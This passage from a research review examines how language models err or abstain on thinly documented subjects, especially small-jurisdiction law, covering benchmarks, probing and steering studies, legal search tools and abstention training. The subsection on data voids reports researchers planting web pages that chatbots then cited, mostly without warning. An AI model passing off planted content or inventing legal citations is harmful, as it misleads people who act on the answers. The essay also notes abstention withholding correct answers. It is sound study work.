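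Between November 2025 and September 2026, the best score on these questions rose from 4.8 to 44, partly because models gave fewer wrong answers. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at its highest reasoning setting, had a hallucination rate of 51%, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and was no less accurate. The hallucination rate is the share of questions a model answered wrongly, out of those it did not answer correctly.

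In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy from AA-Omniscience. Gemini 4 Carbon ranks first on the new version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Most models' scores fell because of the change, so the old and new scores don't form a single trend.

The best model depends on how much harm an error would do. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, and its score of 46 implies that it gets about 22% of all questions wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon's score and its hallucination rate of 11% imply that it gets about 59% right and 5% wrong. If the test deducted three points for each wrong answer, Carbon would score about 45 and Fable about 2. Someone who can easily check the answers might prefer Fable, while a tenant who will act on the answer would be safer with Carbon. However, the models answered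 under the existing instruction, and might abstain more if it stated a higher penalty.

Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. It isn't among the top three on the overall score, which means it answers fewer than half of the questions correctly. It has presumably become very good at withholding wrong answers, but the test can't show how many correct answers it also withholds.

The ranking of models also varies by field. In the original test, Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and in science. Grok 4 Fast was sixteenth overall but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics. The current page shows results for each field and programming language as colours, scaled from the worst model to the best. The colours can help a lawyer choose a model, but they don't show whether models are less reliable in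 law than in medicine, or in a rare programming language than in Python.

AA-Omniscience also does not sort its questions by rarity. A difficult question may concern a minor detail of a well-documented subject. One of its examples is about which county contained a farm in a 1963 Arkansas case. Jackson and colleagues note that all the questions are in English and that many of the sources come from the United States, Britain and other English-speaking countries. Even the best score can't show how often a model would abstain when asked about Samoan law.

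### Errors and refusals as documentation thins

*FactNet* (Shen, Lai and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring this. Its database links Wikidata facts to passages in 316 language editions of Wikipedia. Five languages supply 63% of the passages, and the bottom 200 supply less than 3%. The researchers took 2,000 facts from three tiers of languages, from the best documented (Tier 1) to the least (Tier 3), and asked GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5-72B about them without any supporting text. Both models are now well out of date.

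| | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: wrong, of questions answered | 22.4% | 35.7% | 44.1% |
| GPT-4o: declined to answer | 2.1% | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B: wrong, of questions answered | 27.8% | 39.2% | 48.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B: declined to answer | 1.9% | 2.5% | 3.2% |

Refusals rose as errors rose, but not nearly enough. For every 1,000 questions in each tier, GPT-4o would give about 219 wrong answers in Tier 1 and 426 in Tier 3, while its refusals would rise from 21 to 35. That is about 15 extra wrong answers for each extra refusal.

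The largest group of errors, 34%, came from confusing related entities with similar names, and 28% came from substituting one date for another, such as a date of death for a date of birth. Such answers are plausible, so a user would have little reason to question them. On the English facts, GPT-4o was wrong about 34% of dates but only 13% of locations, which are probably easier to guess.

Shen and colleagues built the questions from English labels, which suggests the gap reflects how well documented the facts were rather than how well the models read other languages. But the least-documented tier may also contain harder facts or more database errors.

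The models also received a plain question with no invitation to abstain, so the low refusal rates show their default behaviour. They might have declined more often with an instruction like the one in AA-Omniscience.

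## Studies of the internal signals of knowing and not knowing

A model can give the same fluent wrong answer whether its weights contain the right answer or nothing relevant. Researchers try to distinguish these cases by examining the model's internal activity. This requires access to the weights, so most of these studies use small open models.

### Reading and changing a model's activity

A model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. In Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, each list has 2,304 numbers.

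A probe is a small program that researchers train to predict something from a model's activations. To build a correctness probe, they mark the model's answers to many questions as right or wrong and train the probe to predict the marks. They usually report the probe's AUROC, which measures how well its scores separate right answers from wrong ones. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

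Another method breaks activations down into features, which are patterns that each tend to respond to one recognisable thing. A separate network called a sparse autoencoder learns thousands of them, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers can then turn a feature up or down, which they call steering:

new activations = old activations + α × feature pattern

where α sets the strength and direction of the push.

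A successful probe shows that the activations contain some information, but the model may not use it. Steering can show that a feature affects the answer, but unnaturally strong steering may not reveal how the model normally works. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) draws this distinction for some of the features described next.

### Features for familiar names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got them all wrong. They looked for features inside the models that were active almost exclusively on one group. The features that best separated known from unknown names did so for all four types of name. For example, the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine" activated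 a known-entity feature, while the invented "Turquoise Submarine" activated an unknown-entity feature.

The researchers then asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown names. When they turned up the unknown-entity feature, the model declined to answer almost every time. When they removed that feature's pattern from the model's weights, it declined much less often. Turning up the known-entity feature reduced refusals only slightly, but in one example it made the model invent facts about a nonexistent player it had previously declined to discuss. The effects were similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

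These features also affect recall. Turning up the unknown-entity feature made later parts of the model draw less on the name, even when it was famous.

Ferrando and colleagues discarded every name for which the model's results fell between their two groups. Thinly documented subjects probably produce many such cases, because a model may have learned only one fact about a small court.

### Declining by default

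Anthropic's 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, published in its Transformer Circuits Thread, traced how similar features influence each other. A group of "can't answer" features was active by default when a user asked a question. Features for familiar people and known answers suppressed this group, which allowed the model to answer.

When the researchers asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model replied that it had no definitive record of him. After they strengthened the known-answer features, it named a seemingly random sport, such as chess. When they asked about Michael Jordan and weakened those features, the model sometimes replied with words such as "Underspecified" instead of "Basketball".

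The explanation is incomplete. Turning up the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the Jordan question, and the other interventions had to be strong to work. The researchers also selected examples in which their method had worked.

Other models may have a different default. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that Qwen3-1.7B tries to answer by default. All 147 of its refusals concerned events after its training data ended, and the researchers found no feature that marked its invented answers. A model like this might decline a question about last month's amendment but answer one about an obscure older law.

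A familiarity signal also doesn't necessarily show how well known something is. Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, trained probes that separated real names from invented ones in every model family tested. In models adapted to Polish, the probes' scores also correlated with popularity, at 0.28 to 0.57. In Gemma-4 and Qwen3 the correlation was at most 0.11, so in those models the probes could detect invented names but gave little indication of whether a real one was obscure.

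Steering this signal in Gemma-4-12B raised refusals from 24% to 100% for well-known names and cut them from 73% to 0% for unknown ones. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) also found that steering internal confidence changed whether models abstained. Confidence predicted abstention in all four models, but their usual abstention rates ranged from 27% to 82%. Two models with equally good internal signals could therefore abstain at very different rates if their confidence thresholds for answering differ.

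### Familiar names and unknown facts

A model can recognise a name without knowing the fact in question. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named a famous paper that he did not write. Some of the known-answer features were weakly active, and turning them down far enough made the model decline to answer. The model probably recognised Karpathy's name but could not recall his papers.

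*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* suggests that this gap is wider for more famous subjects. Text may mention a famous bridge thousands of times but seldom give its opening year. Models answered 37–47% of questions about founding years incorrectly, compared with less than 1% of questions about capitals.

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, tested whether such errors differ internally from correct answers. They gave 12,293 factual prompts to Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, then blocked the flow of information from the subject's name and measured how much the probabilities of the possible answers changed. If a wrong answer depended on the name more than correct answers did on average, they classed it as an association error, such as placing Barack Obama's birth in Chicago, a city closely associated with him. They treated the remaining wrong answers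 as having little connection to the subject, which made those answers closer to guesses.

For Llama, probes separated guesses from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.91–0.93, but the AUROC for association errors was only 0.58–0.69. The probability the model gave its answer did not separate association errors from correct answers (AUROC 0.49). After being trained to refuse, the model refused on 33% of new examples of association errors, compared with 82% for guesses. Part of the contrast follows from the definition, since Cheang and colleagues selected association errors for resembling correct answers in one respect. But association errors also resembled correct answers in parts of the model that the definition did not involve.

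For the least popular subjects, 94% of Llama's answers were guesses and only 1% were association errors. For the most popular, the figures were 34% and 14%. This seems encouraging for thinly documented subjects, because most errors on obscure names were guesses, which probes detect well. But questions about these subjects often contain a familiar name too, which may make association errors more likely.

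For example, Britain, India, Singapore and Samoa all have a Companies Act. If someone asks about a director's duties under Samoa's act, the familiar words "Companies Act" might activate the model's known-answer features and suppress its default of declining to answer. The model could then give the rule it associates most strongly with those words, perhaps the British one. None of these studies tested this hypothesis on statutes.

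Related work makes it plausible that a model asked about Samoa's Companies Act would answer with a better-known country's law. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025) describes questions that share some words with a more popular subject. The model gives too little weight to the words that distinguish the two and returns the popular subject's answer. Here "Companies Act" would be the shared words and "Samoa" the distinguishing one. In an example from *Distributional Semantics Tracing* (2025), a prompt describes the little-known entrepreneur Elon Ganor, but associations with Elon Musk grow stronger from layer to layer until the model answers "Musk".

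"Turquoise Submarine" is evidence against the hypothesis, because it activated the unknown-entity feature even though it contains a familiar word in a familiar pattern. A model might similarly treat "Samoa's Companies Act" as unfamiliar. Alrajeh's finding that models attributed European data rights to invented articles of Saudi law fits the hypothesis, but she did not examine the models' activations.

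A researcher could test this on an open model by asking the same question about several countries' Companies Acts, including one from an invented country. If the hypothesis is right, the known-entity features should be active for Samoa's act even when the model gets its rules wrong, and reducing their activity should make the model decline to answer.

### Right answers that a model does not give

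A model sometimes gives a wrong answer even though its activations point to the right one. Ruscio and Thompson studied this in *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026), using eight Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They asked each model 500 questions from PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects, and the models got only 14–28% right.

For each failure, the researchers checked whether they could decode the first token of the right answer from the model's middle layers. They counted it as decodable if it scored higher than every wrong answer in a set of up to eight of the same type. They succeeded for 23–42% of failures using the model's own output step and for 27–31% using a trained probe. A control probe trained on random labels succeeded for 10–15%, close to the roughly 11% expected by chance with eight alternatives.

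Ruscio and Thompson then strengthened the signal for the right first token to the level typical of each model's correct answers. This made the model choose that token in 83–92% of failures, but the full answer was right in only 30.5–38%. Failures with a decodable answer were no easier to correct than the rest. The edit also requires knowing the right answer, so it can't serve as a remedy. (These figures are from a revised version of the paper, which corrected an error in how the original read the final layer.)

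These failures also depended on phrasing, as a model sometimes answered one version of a question correctly but failed on another. Copying late-layer activations from the successful version into the failed one recovered the first token in 56–89% of cases, compared with 0–12% when the activations came from a different question. Rephrasing can therefore help, but a user who gets two different answers still has to work out which is right.

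A separate paper with the same main title, *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026), found that uncertainty about the first token alone separates right from wrong answers nearly as well as average uncertainty over the whole answer. But a model can repeat an error. In *Knowing Without Naming* (2026), Qwen2.5-72B gave the same wrong word for a definition in all 21 attempts.

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measured how much knowledge stays hidden in this way. They sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, they paired every right answer with every wrong one and calculated

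knowledge score = pairs with the right answer ranked higher / all pairs

They compared rankings based on the model's output probabilities with rankings from a probe. One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine also called the B58, and Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%. Its output probabilities ranked three of the eight pairs correctly, while the probe ranked all eight correctly.

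Across Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma 2 9B, the probe scored on average 40% higher, in relative terms, than the best method based on output probabilities. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. When none of the 1,000 answers was right, the researchers added the right one by hand. For 9% of all questions, the probe ranked this added answer above every wrong one, even though the model had never produced it. The figure was 7.2% under stricter conditions.

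These results agree with Calderon and colleagues' behavioural evidence that models encode facts they can't recall, but some successes may reflect plausibility instead of stored knowledge. Letting the probe choose among the 1,000 answers raised accuracy only slightly, from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the right answer had always been among the choices.

### Probes trained on common subjects

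Gekhman and colleagues trained their probe on about 2,000 questions of the same four types as the test questions. Nobody is likely to have that many marked answers about a small country's law, so a probe for that subject would probably have to be trained on better-documented ones.

The most direct recent evidence on whether this works comes from *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (Bhandari, M R and colleagues, November 2026), which trained probes on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, and tested them on PopQA without further training. The researchers suspected that ordinary probes rely partly on clues such as an answer's length. To prevent this, they added "True" or "False" after each answer and trained new probes to predict whether the added word was correct, using equal numbers of each combination of answer (right or wrong) and added word. The table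 gives AUROC.

| Model | Ordinary probe, TriviaQA | Ordinary probe, PopQA | New probe, TriviaQA | New probe, PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.57 |

Every probe scored above chance on PopQA, but two of the three simpler probes for Gemma did so by margins too small to distinguish from chance. No probe was accurate enough to rely on for a single answer. The new probe lost little accuracy in Llama but lost most of its advantage over guessing in Qwen.

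When Bhandari and colleagues gave the Gemma probe only the 16 strongest patterns in the activations, it kept 72% of its advantage over guessing on TriviaQA, but its result on PopQA was no longer distinguishable from chance. A developer who tested only common subjects could easily miss this problem.

Rarity may not explain the whole drop. PopQA also contains well-known subjects, and the models more often asked for clarification on its questions, which counted as wrong. The models were also very small, so probes on larger ones might transfer better.

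Probes can also be less reliable in a new field or on longer answers than those they were trained on. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) found that probes transferred reasonably well between datasets in the same field but not consistently between fields, such as from factual questions to mathematics. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), probes trained on short answers scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long ones. A law firm that wanted a probe to flag errors in legal advice would therefore need long answers about the relevant law, marked for errors, and these are hardest to obtain where the law is thinly documented.

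## Trials of search, specialist training and abstention training

A law firm that can't collect enough marked answers to train a probe has other ways to reduce errors. It can connect a model to a search system, train it on more text about the subject, or get it to decline questions it would probably answer wrongly. Researchers have tried all three, though rarely on the most thinly documented subjects.

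### The steps of a search

A retrieval-augmented system has to find documents that might contain the answer, select the relevant ones, read them correctly and base its answer on them. For the Jersey deposit question, it must find the 2014 Regulations and select them over the far more numerous pages about English deposits. It must then follow the reference to the standard scale of fines and give the £10,000 figure, even if the model would give a different one without the documents.

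Search can help a lot when suitable documents exist. *Investigating the Role of Reasoning-Language Alignment in Monolingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tested two models on German questions about Aventuria, a fictional world. Without documents, both models scored close to the lowest possible rating. The larger model did no better than the smaller one, and its errors were harder to spot because it named things that exist in Aventuria instead of making them up. Every version with search scored far higher.

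The first step often fails because people and documents use different words. *Where Does Retrieval Fail?* (2026), a study of search for farming advice, notes that everyday questions often don't match the formal vocabulary of the documents that answer them. It adds that meaning-based search programs often do worse in low-resource languages, partly because they split words into fragments. In *BabelArena* (2026), which tested AI agents on shopping tasks, all five models ran more searches in low-resource languages than in English. On one Telugu task, an agent started with English search phrases that returned nothing.

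Selecting relevant documents is harder when few exist, because a search program usually returns its closest matches even if none is relevant. If only one page covers Jersey deposits, most of the results will be about other places. *Simorgh at SemEval-2026 task 7* (2026), which describes a system for questions about different cultures, reports this problem when the system's collection has too few suitable documents.

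This problem is worse in law, as Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) explain in *Hallucination-Free?*. Most search programs rank documents by how similar their text is to the question, but similar text may come from the wrong jurisdiction or decade. Even when the search finds the right document, a model may apply a general rule that was common in its training data instead of the exception in the document.

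### Commercial legal tools

Magesh and colleagues put 202 questions to three American legal research tools in spring 2024. They counted a response as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support its claim. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated in about 17% of responses, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research in 33%. All three hallucinated less than GPT-4 did without search. Rates were slightly higher on questions about a particular jurisdiction or period, but also high on general ones.

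The legal tool Ask Practical Law AI searched only articles by its publisher's own lawyers, not statutes or judgments. It gave incomplete responses, including refusals, to 62% of the questions, and about half of its complete answers were hallucinated. The small collection made the tool refuse more often but did not make its other answers reliable.

A search can also return a result when no correct one exists. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, it offered a real case that a different judge had decided. A question about an unpublished ruling in a small jurisdiction could easily produce the same kind of error.

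Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) compared ChatGPT and three specialist products on 200 American legal research questions. When the products gave an answer, their accuracy was 78–81%. Average scores were 14 points lower on the 14 questions that involved more than one jurisdiction, although ChatGPT's did not fall. Everyone had trouble with the only question about all 50 states. One product timed out, another relied on an incomplete secondary source, and ChatGPT and the human lawyers gave correct answers with weak citations. Fourteen questions are too few for a firm conclusion, and companies could withdraw their products before publication.

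*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) used 1,647 yes-or-no questions about whether a state's unemployment insurance law contains a given provision. The answers came from a survey that lawyers at the US Department of Labor take about six months to compile.

| System | Accuracy | "Yes" answers that were right | Existing provisions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 50% | 91% |
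| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 69% | 29% |
| Ordinary retrieval | 66% | 57% | 81% |
| STARA | 83% | 76% | 87% |
| STARA, after corrections | 92% | 94% | 89% |

Always answering "yes" would have scored 50%. Westlaw AI found most of the real provisions but also reported many that did not exist. For example, it misread laws that let states deduct child support from unemployment benefits as allowing them to recover overpaid food stamps. Lexis+ AI missed most of the provisions. On a sample of 24 questions, asking it about three states at a time instead of all 50 changed half its answers and raised its accuracy from 66% to 83%.

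STARA, which some of the same researchers had helped to develop, goes through a state's whole unemployment code and attaches the relevant definitions and cross-references to each provision. Of its 181 apparent false alarms, 135 were real provisions that the government's lawyers had missed. The researchers did not check the commercial tools' errors as fully, so STARA's corrected score of 92% is not comparable with those tools' scores. Westlaw's tool also accepted only 300 characters, so the researchers had to shorten the background to each question.

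STARA needs about 20 minutes per state to answer a batch of five questions. This is slow for a 50-state survey, but a small jurisdiction has only one set of laws. A system could reasonably read all of Jersey's tenancy legislation for every question, which would avoid the risk of selecting the wrong provision. It would still have to interpret what it read, and STARA sometimes reported expired rules as current, such as a Michigan formula for benefits that began before October 2000.

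### Live search on local rules

These legal tests compare products rather than comparing well-documented places with thinly documented ones. *CIVI* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) comes closer by comparing levels of government. Its 4,097 multiple-choice questions are based on official pages in Canada, the United States and Australia and cover matters such as eligibility, fees and deadlines. Ten models from late 2025 and early 2026 could each run up to three rounds of web searches.

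Average accuracy was 65.6% on federal questions, 62.6% on state or provincial ones and 56.7% on local ones. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 78% overall. Five volunteers with an ordinary search engine and unlimited time averaged 93% on a sample of the questions, so the information could usually be found. The difference between federal and local accuracy varied widely by model. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 22.5 points lower on local questions, while GPT-5.4 scored 1.9 points higher.

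To find out why models failed, Liu and colleagues turned search off and gave each model the correct page for every question it had got wrong. If the model then answered correctly, they checked what it had done the first time. On average, models had not searched at all in 34.5% of failures and had searched without finding the page in 37.6%. In most of the rest, they had found the page but still answered wrongly. Only a few errors persisted when the researchers supplied the page.

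The researchers contrast the first two causes, which make up 72% of failures, with gaps in what models know. But a model that answers wrongly from memory also has a gap in its knowledge, which it failed to fill by looking the answer up. The figure for pages not found may also be too high, because only the exact page the question came from counts as found. A model might have read the same rule on another official page and misunderstood it.

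Most models searched more often on local questions, which suggests some ability to detect gaps in their knowledge. GPT-5.2 Chat searched on 19% of federal questions and 81% of local ones. Gemini 3 Flash searched on only 28% of local questions, and it was the only model that tended not to search on questions that were harder than average for it. The published figures imply that it would have scored about 66% with search turned off, compared with 62% with search available.

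Letting models search repeatedly, and decide when and how, raised average accuracy by 10 points over answering from memory. A single automatic search raised it by less than one point, so a company that adds a basic document search to a chatbot may gain very little on questions like these.

Even local governments in these countries are better documented than many small states, and every question had an official web page with the answer. The test was also entirely in English. We expect models to fail to find a page much more often for places whose regulations are not online.

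The evidence for other languages is less direct. *Sources of Truth* (Nguyen, Noorily and colleagues, 2026) counted the sources that ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Overview cited when asked three questions about mental health in seven languages during the summer of 2026, but did not check whether the answers were right. ChatGPT cited an average of 17.5 sources in English and 4.3 in Twi, a language of Ghana, and none in a third of its Twi responses. Perplexity cited between 8.6 and 10.2 in every language, so a shortage of pages can't fully explain ChatGPT's drop. ChatGPT also cited nothing in 23% of its Japanese responses, although Japanese has plenty of text online.

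### When the few pages are wrong

A data void is a search for which little or no reliable content exists. On a well-documented subject, a false page appears alongside many accurate ones, but in a data void it may be the only page a model finds.

Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, measured how easily this can happen. They published one web page on each of 56 such topics and then asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about them. The page's content or a link to it appeared in 31% of responses. When a model used or cited the content, it added a warning only 26.8% of the time. Asking in a sceptical tone made little difference.

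The researchers chose topics with few reliable competing pages, and their questions used the wording of the planted pages, so the 31% rate doesn't apply to ordinary questions. A link in a response also doesn't show that the user believed the page. Still, the experiment shows that an answer can rest on a single page, and that models don't reliably warn users when it does.

An old blog post that gives the former £2,000 fine could mislead a model about Jersey in the same way as a planted page. Official sources reduce the risk, but models also use other sources. In the *CIVI* test, government sites made up 63–71% of the pages that models cited, depending on the model.

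Wikipedia is often one of the largest sources of text in a small language, and its smaller editions can be both valuable and unreliable. *Information Asymmetry across Language Varieties* (2026) tested models on facts that appeared in the Cantonese and Bavarian editions but not on the matching Mandarin and German pages. Models consistently failed to answer from memory, so a search that ignored the small editions would miss information that models don't have.

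Some small Wikipedia editions contain less information than their size suggests. *A Gamified Evaluation and Recruitment Platform for Low Resource Language Machine Translation* (2025) cites a study that found a lot of standard filler text and a narrow vocabulary in Wikipedia pages in Indonesian languages. Machine translation is also a concern, because an error repeated in a translated article can look like independent confirmation. Neither study measured how often poor articles lead models to wrong answers, so we don't know how large this problem is.

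### Specialist training

Extra training is meant to add the missing knowledge to a model's weights. It has worked best when the new text covered the material on the test, as with the tables in mobile network specifications and the fictional case reports on rare diseases.

Specialist training may help little if the text teaches a model how specialists write but states each fact only once or twice. The confident style of a legal opinion appears in every example, but a particular deadline may appear just once. *CalibraRL* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier evidence that models learn unfamiliar facts more slowly than facts that agree with what they have already learned, and that training on unfamiliar facts may increase hallucination. A plausible reason is that training rewards the model for giving answers it hasn't learned, and it learns to do the same with other questions.

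This could be why some, but not all, specialist models explained invented terms more often than their general counterparts. A buyer should therefore test a specialist model on questions it should decline as well as questions it should answer.

Training is also a poor way to keep up with changes in the law. When Jersey amends a fine, the government can replace one page on its website, and a search system can use the new page straight away. A specialist model would keep giving the old figure until somebody retrained it, and even then it would have been trained on the old figure more often than the new one.

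### Asking a model to weigh the cost of an error

Search and extra training won't supply every answer, so a model also needs to decline to answer when it is likely to be wrong. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) try to achieve this with instructions alone, without changing the model's weights. They tell the model to state its confidence and follow five principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence. They also tell it that it will score α for a correct answer, −β for a wrong one and γ for "I don't know".

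Like the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues proposed, these scores imply a confidence threshold, which here is (β + γ)/(α + β). In the main test, α and β were 1 and γ was 0.4, so a model that maximised its score would answer only when it was more than 70% likely to be right.

After each abstention, the researchers made the model guess, which showed how often it had withheld an answer that would have been correct. The table gives results for GPT-5 mini on PopQA, the question set with many obscure subjects.

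| Method | Questions answered | Wrong, of those answered | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 97% | 53% | 1% |
| Told to say "I don't know" if unsure | 29% | 22% | 53% |
| Cut-off on stated confidence | 56% | 32% | 18% |
| I-CALM | 56% | 36% | 19% |

For every 1,000 questions, I-CALM cut wrong answers from about 517 to 200 and right answers from about 453 to 364, preventing more than three errors for each correct answer lost. Simply telling the model to admit ignorance prevented even more errors, but the model then withheld over half of its correct answers. With that instruction, the small model Llama 3 8B answered almost no questions.

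More than a third of the answers GPT-5 mini still gave were wrong. If it had answered only when its real chance of being right was above 70%, no more than about 30% would have been wrong, so it was evidently still overconfident or did not fully act on the scores.

For GPT-5 mini, a simple cut-off on stated confidence worked slightly better than I-CALM for choosing which answers to withhold. I-CALM worked better for the other two models, Llama 3 8B and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. It also lowered the expected calibration error of the answers GPT-5 mini gave, from 0.20 to 0.15.

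### Training a model to abstain

CalibraRL changes the model itself through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many responses and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. Earlier methods gave every wrong answer the same penalty. Zhang and colleagues add a penalty for confidence that doesn't match the result:

- reward for a correct answer = 1 − 0.5 × (1 − c)²
- reward for a wrong answer = −1 − 0.5 × c²

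where c is the average probability that the model gave to the words of its answer. A wrong answer scores about −1.41 at 90% confidence and −1.02 at 20%.

The reward for abstaining on a question depends on how often the model answers it correctly. The model responds to each question several times, and the method estimates the probability, w, that the model's answers are right less than half the time. The reward for "I don't know" is then 0.5 × (2w − 1). If the model gives five answers and all are wrong, w is about 0.98 and the reward for abstaining is 0.48. If four of the five are right, w is about 0.11 and the reward is −0.39. This encourages the model to abstain only on questions that it usually gets wrong.

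Across two models and three sets of questions, CalibraRL reduced average calibration error by 30.8%, and the answers the models gave were more often right. The models had documents to read in these tests, so the result applies to products with search. But the questions were general, and the method needs an answer key for training. We can't assume that a model trained this way on general knowledge will be as well calibrated on Samoan law.

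### Training a model to rely less on memory

Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, took the more drastic approach of replacing the names of people, places and organisations in the training text with placeholders such as PERSON184. The model could still learn grammar and reasoning, but had little chance to learn facts about anyone in particular. When someone asks a question, software masks the names in the question and the documents, and puts them back in the answer.

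The researchers trained pairs of small models, with up to 3 billion parameters, on the same text, with names masked for one model in each pair. The masked models could recall almost no facts, but they used documents better than the ordinary models did. On one set of general questions with Wikipedia search, a masked model scored 44.9 and its ordinary counterpart 35.7. The masked model abstained on 19% of questions, compared with 11% for the ordinary one.

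The advantage was larger when the search had missed the right passage (62.7 compared with 54.3) than when the search had found it (89.4 compared with 86.1). This is encouraging for thinly documented subjects, where searches miss more often. A model given a placeholder instead of "Jersey" can't rely on what it learned about Britain, but it might still associate the unmasked words "tenancy deposit" with the English rule.

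Masking may also work worst on obscure names. The software missed 10–13% of names in the training text, and the researchers believe the missed names were more likely to be rare. Larger models might behave differently, and nobody has shown that a leading model could lose its factual memory and keep its other abilities.

### Correct answers withheld on rare subjects

When a model's confidence is accurate, abstention probably loses correct answers mainly on rare subjects. In an invented example, a model has either a 95% or a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, its confidence matches that chance, and it abstains below 70%. We ask it 1,000 questions about each of two subjects.

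| | Common subject | Rare subject |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with a 95% chance | 900 | 200 |
| Questions with a 50% chance | 100 | 800 |
| Right answers if it never abstained | 905 | 590 |
| Right answers withheld | 50 | 400 |
| Wrong answers prevented | 50 | 400 |

The model withholds 6% of its right answers on the common subject and 68% on the rare one. The rare subject also gets most of the benefit, so this isn't necessarily unfair. But if people with rare problems have no other source of help, they lose more when the model withholds a correct answer. A model could reduce this loss by giving the answer with a clear warning and a way to check it.

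Real models tend to be overconfident on subjects they know poorly. They may therefore withhold fewer right answers on those subjects than this example suggests, and give more wrong ones. The 19% figure for I-CALM covers all of PopQA, including its well-known subjects, so it doesn't show whether this happens. Sorting the withheld answers by the popularity of the subject would be a simple way to check.

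The masked models have different drawbacks. They lose their memory of common facts as well as rare ones, and an ordinary model remembers far more common facts than rare ones. Their users therefore depend on search for almost everything.

### Matching the remedy to the failure

Search is the best remedy when the answer is in a document the system can reach, including when the rule has recently changed. Like reasoning, it can also help when a model has encoded a fact but can't recall it. It works much less well if the model doesn't search when it should, or if most of the results concern a better-known place. Limiting the search to official sources for the right jurisdiction would address the second problem, and a small jurisdiction's laws may be short enough to give the model in full.

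Specialist training suits a stable body of knowledge that developers can collect but users can't easily search, such as a company's licensed technical standards. Developers need text that covers each fact repeatedly, which thinly documented subjects tend to lack.

Abstention training is the only one of these remedies that helps when no accessible document contains the answer, although it adds no knowledge. If the ruling that decides a tenant's case exists only on paper in a court's archive, the most useful response is to say so and suggest whom to ask.

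## Audits, incident records and surveys of real use

Researchers chose the questions in all of these trials. When a real tenant gets the wrong rule from a chatbot, usually nobody records it. Courts are the main exception, because a judge who notices an invented case in a party's submissions often mentions it in a written decision.

### Counts of court cases

Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is an online database of court decisions from around the world. Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, includes a decision if the court found or implied that a party had relied on material invented by AI. He also includes a few in which someone alleged AI use but the court did not confirm it. Most entries involve fake citations.

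Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* that the database had 2,334 cases by late November. Vaquill, which sells legal data, produced the most recent breakdown from a copy of the database it downloaded on 12 October 2026.

| Group | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All countries | 2,184 | 100% |
| United States | 1,492 | 68% of all cases |
| US cases involving people without a lawyer | 885 | 59% of US cases |
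| US cases involving lawyers | 587 | 39% of US cases |

Figures for other countries are older. Stephens reports in *Delegating Research to AI is a Risky Proposition* that when the database held just over 550 cases from 25 countries, 373 were from the United States and 39 were from Canada, which ranked second. Canada has about an eighth as many people as the United States, so the two countries had similar numbers of cases per person.

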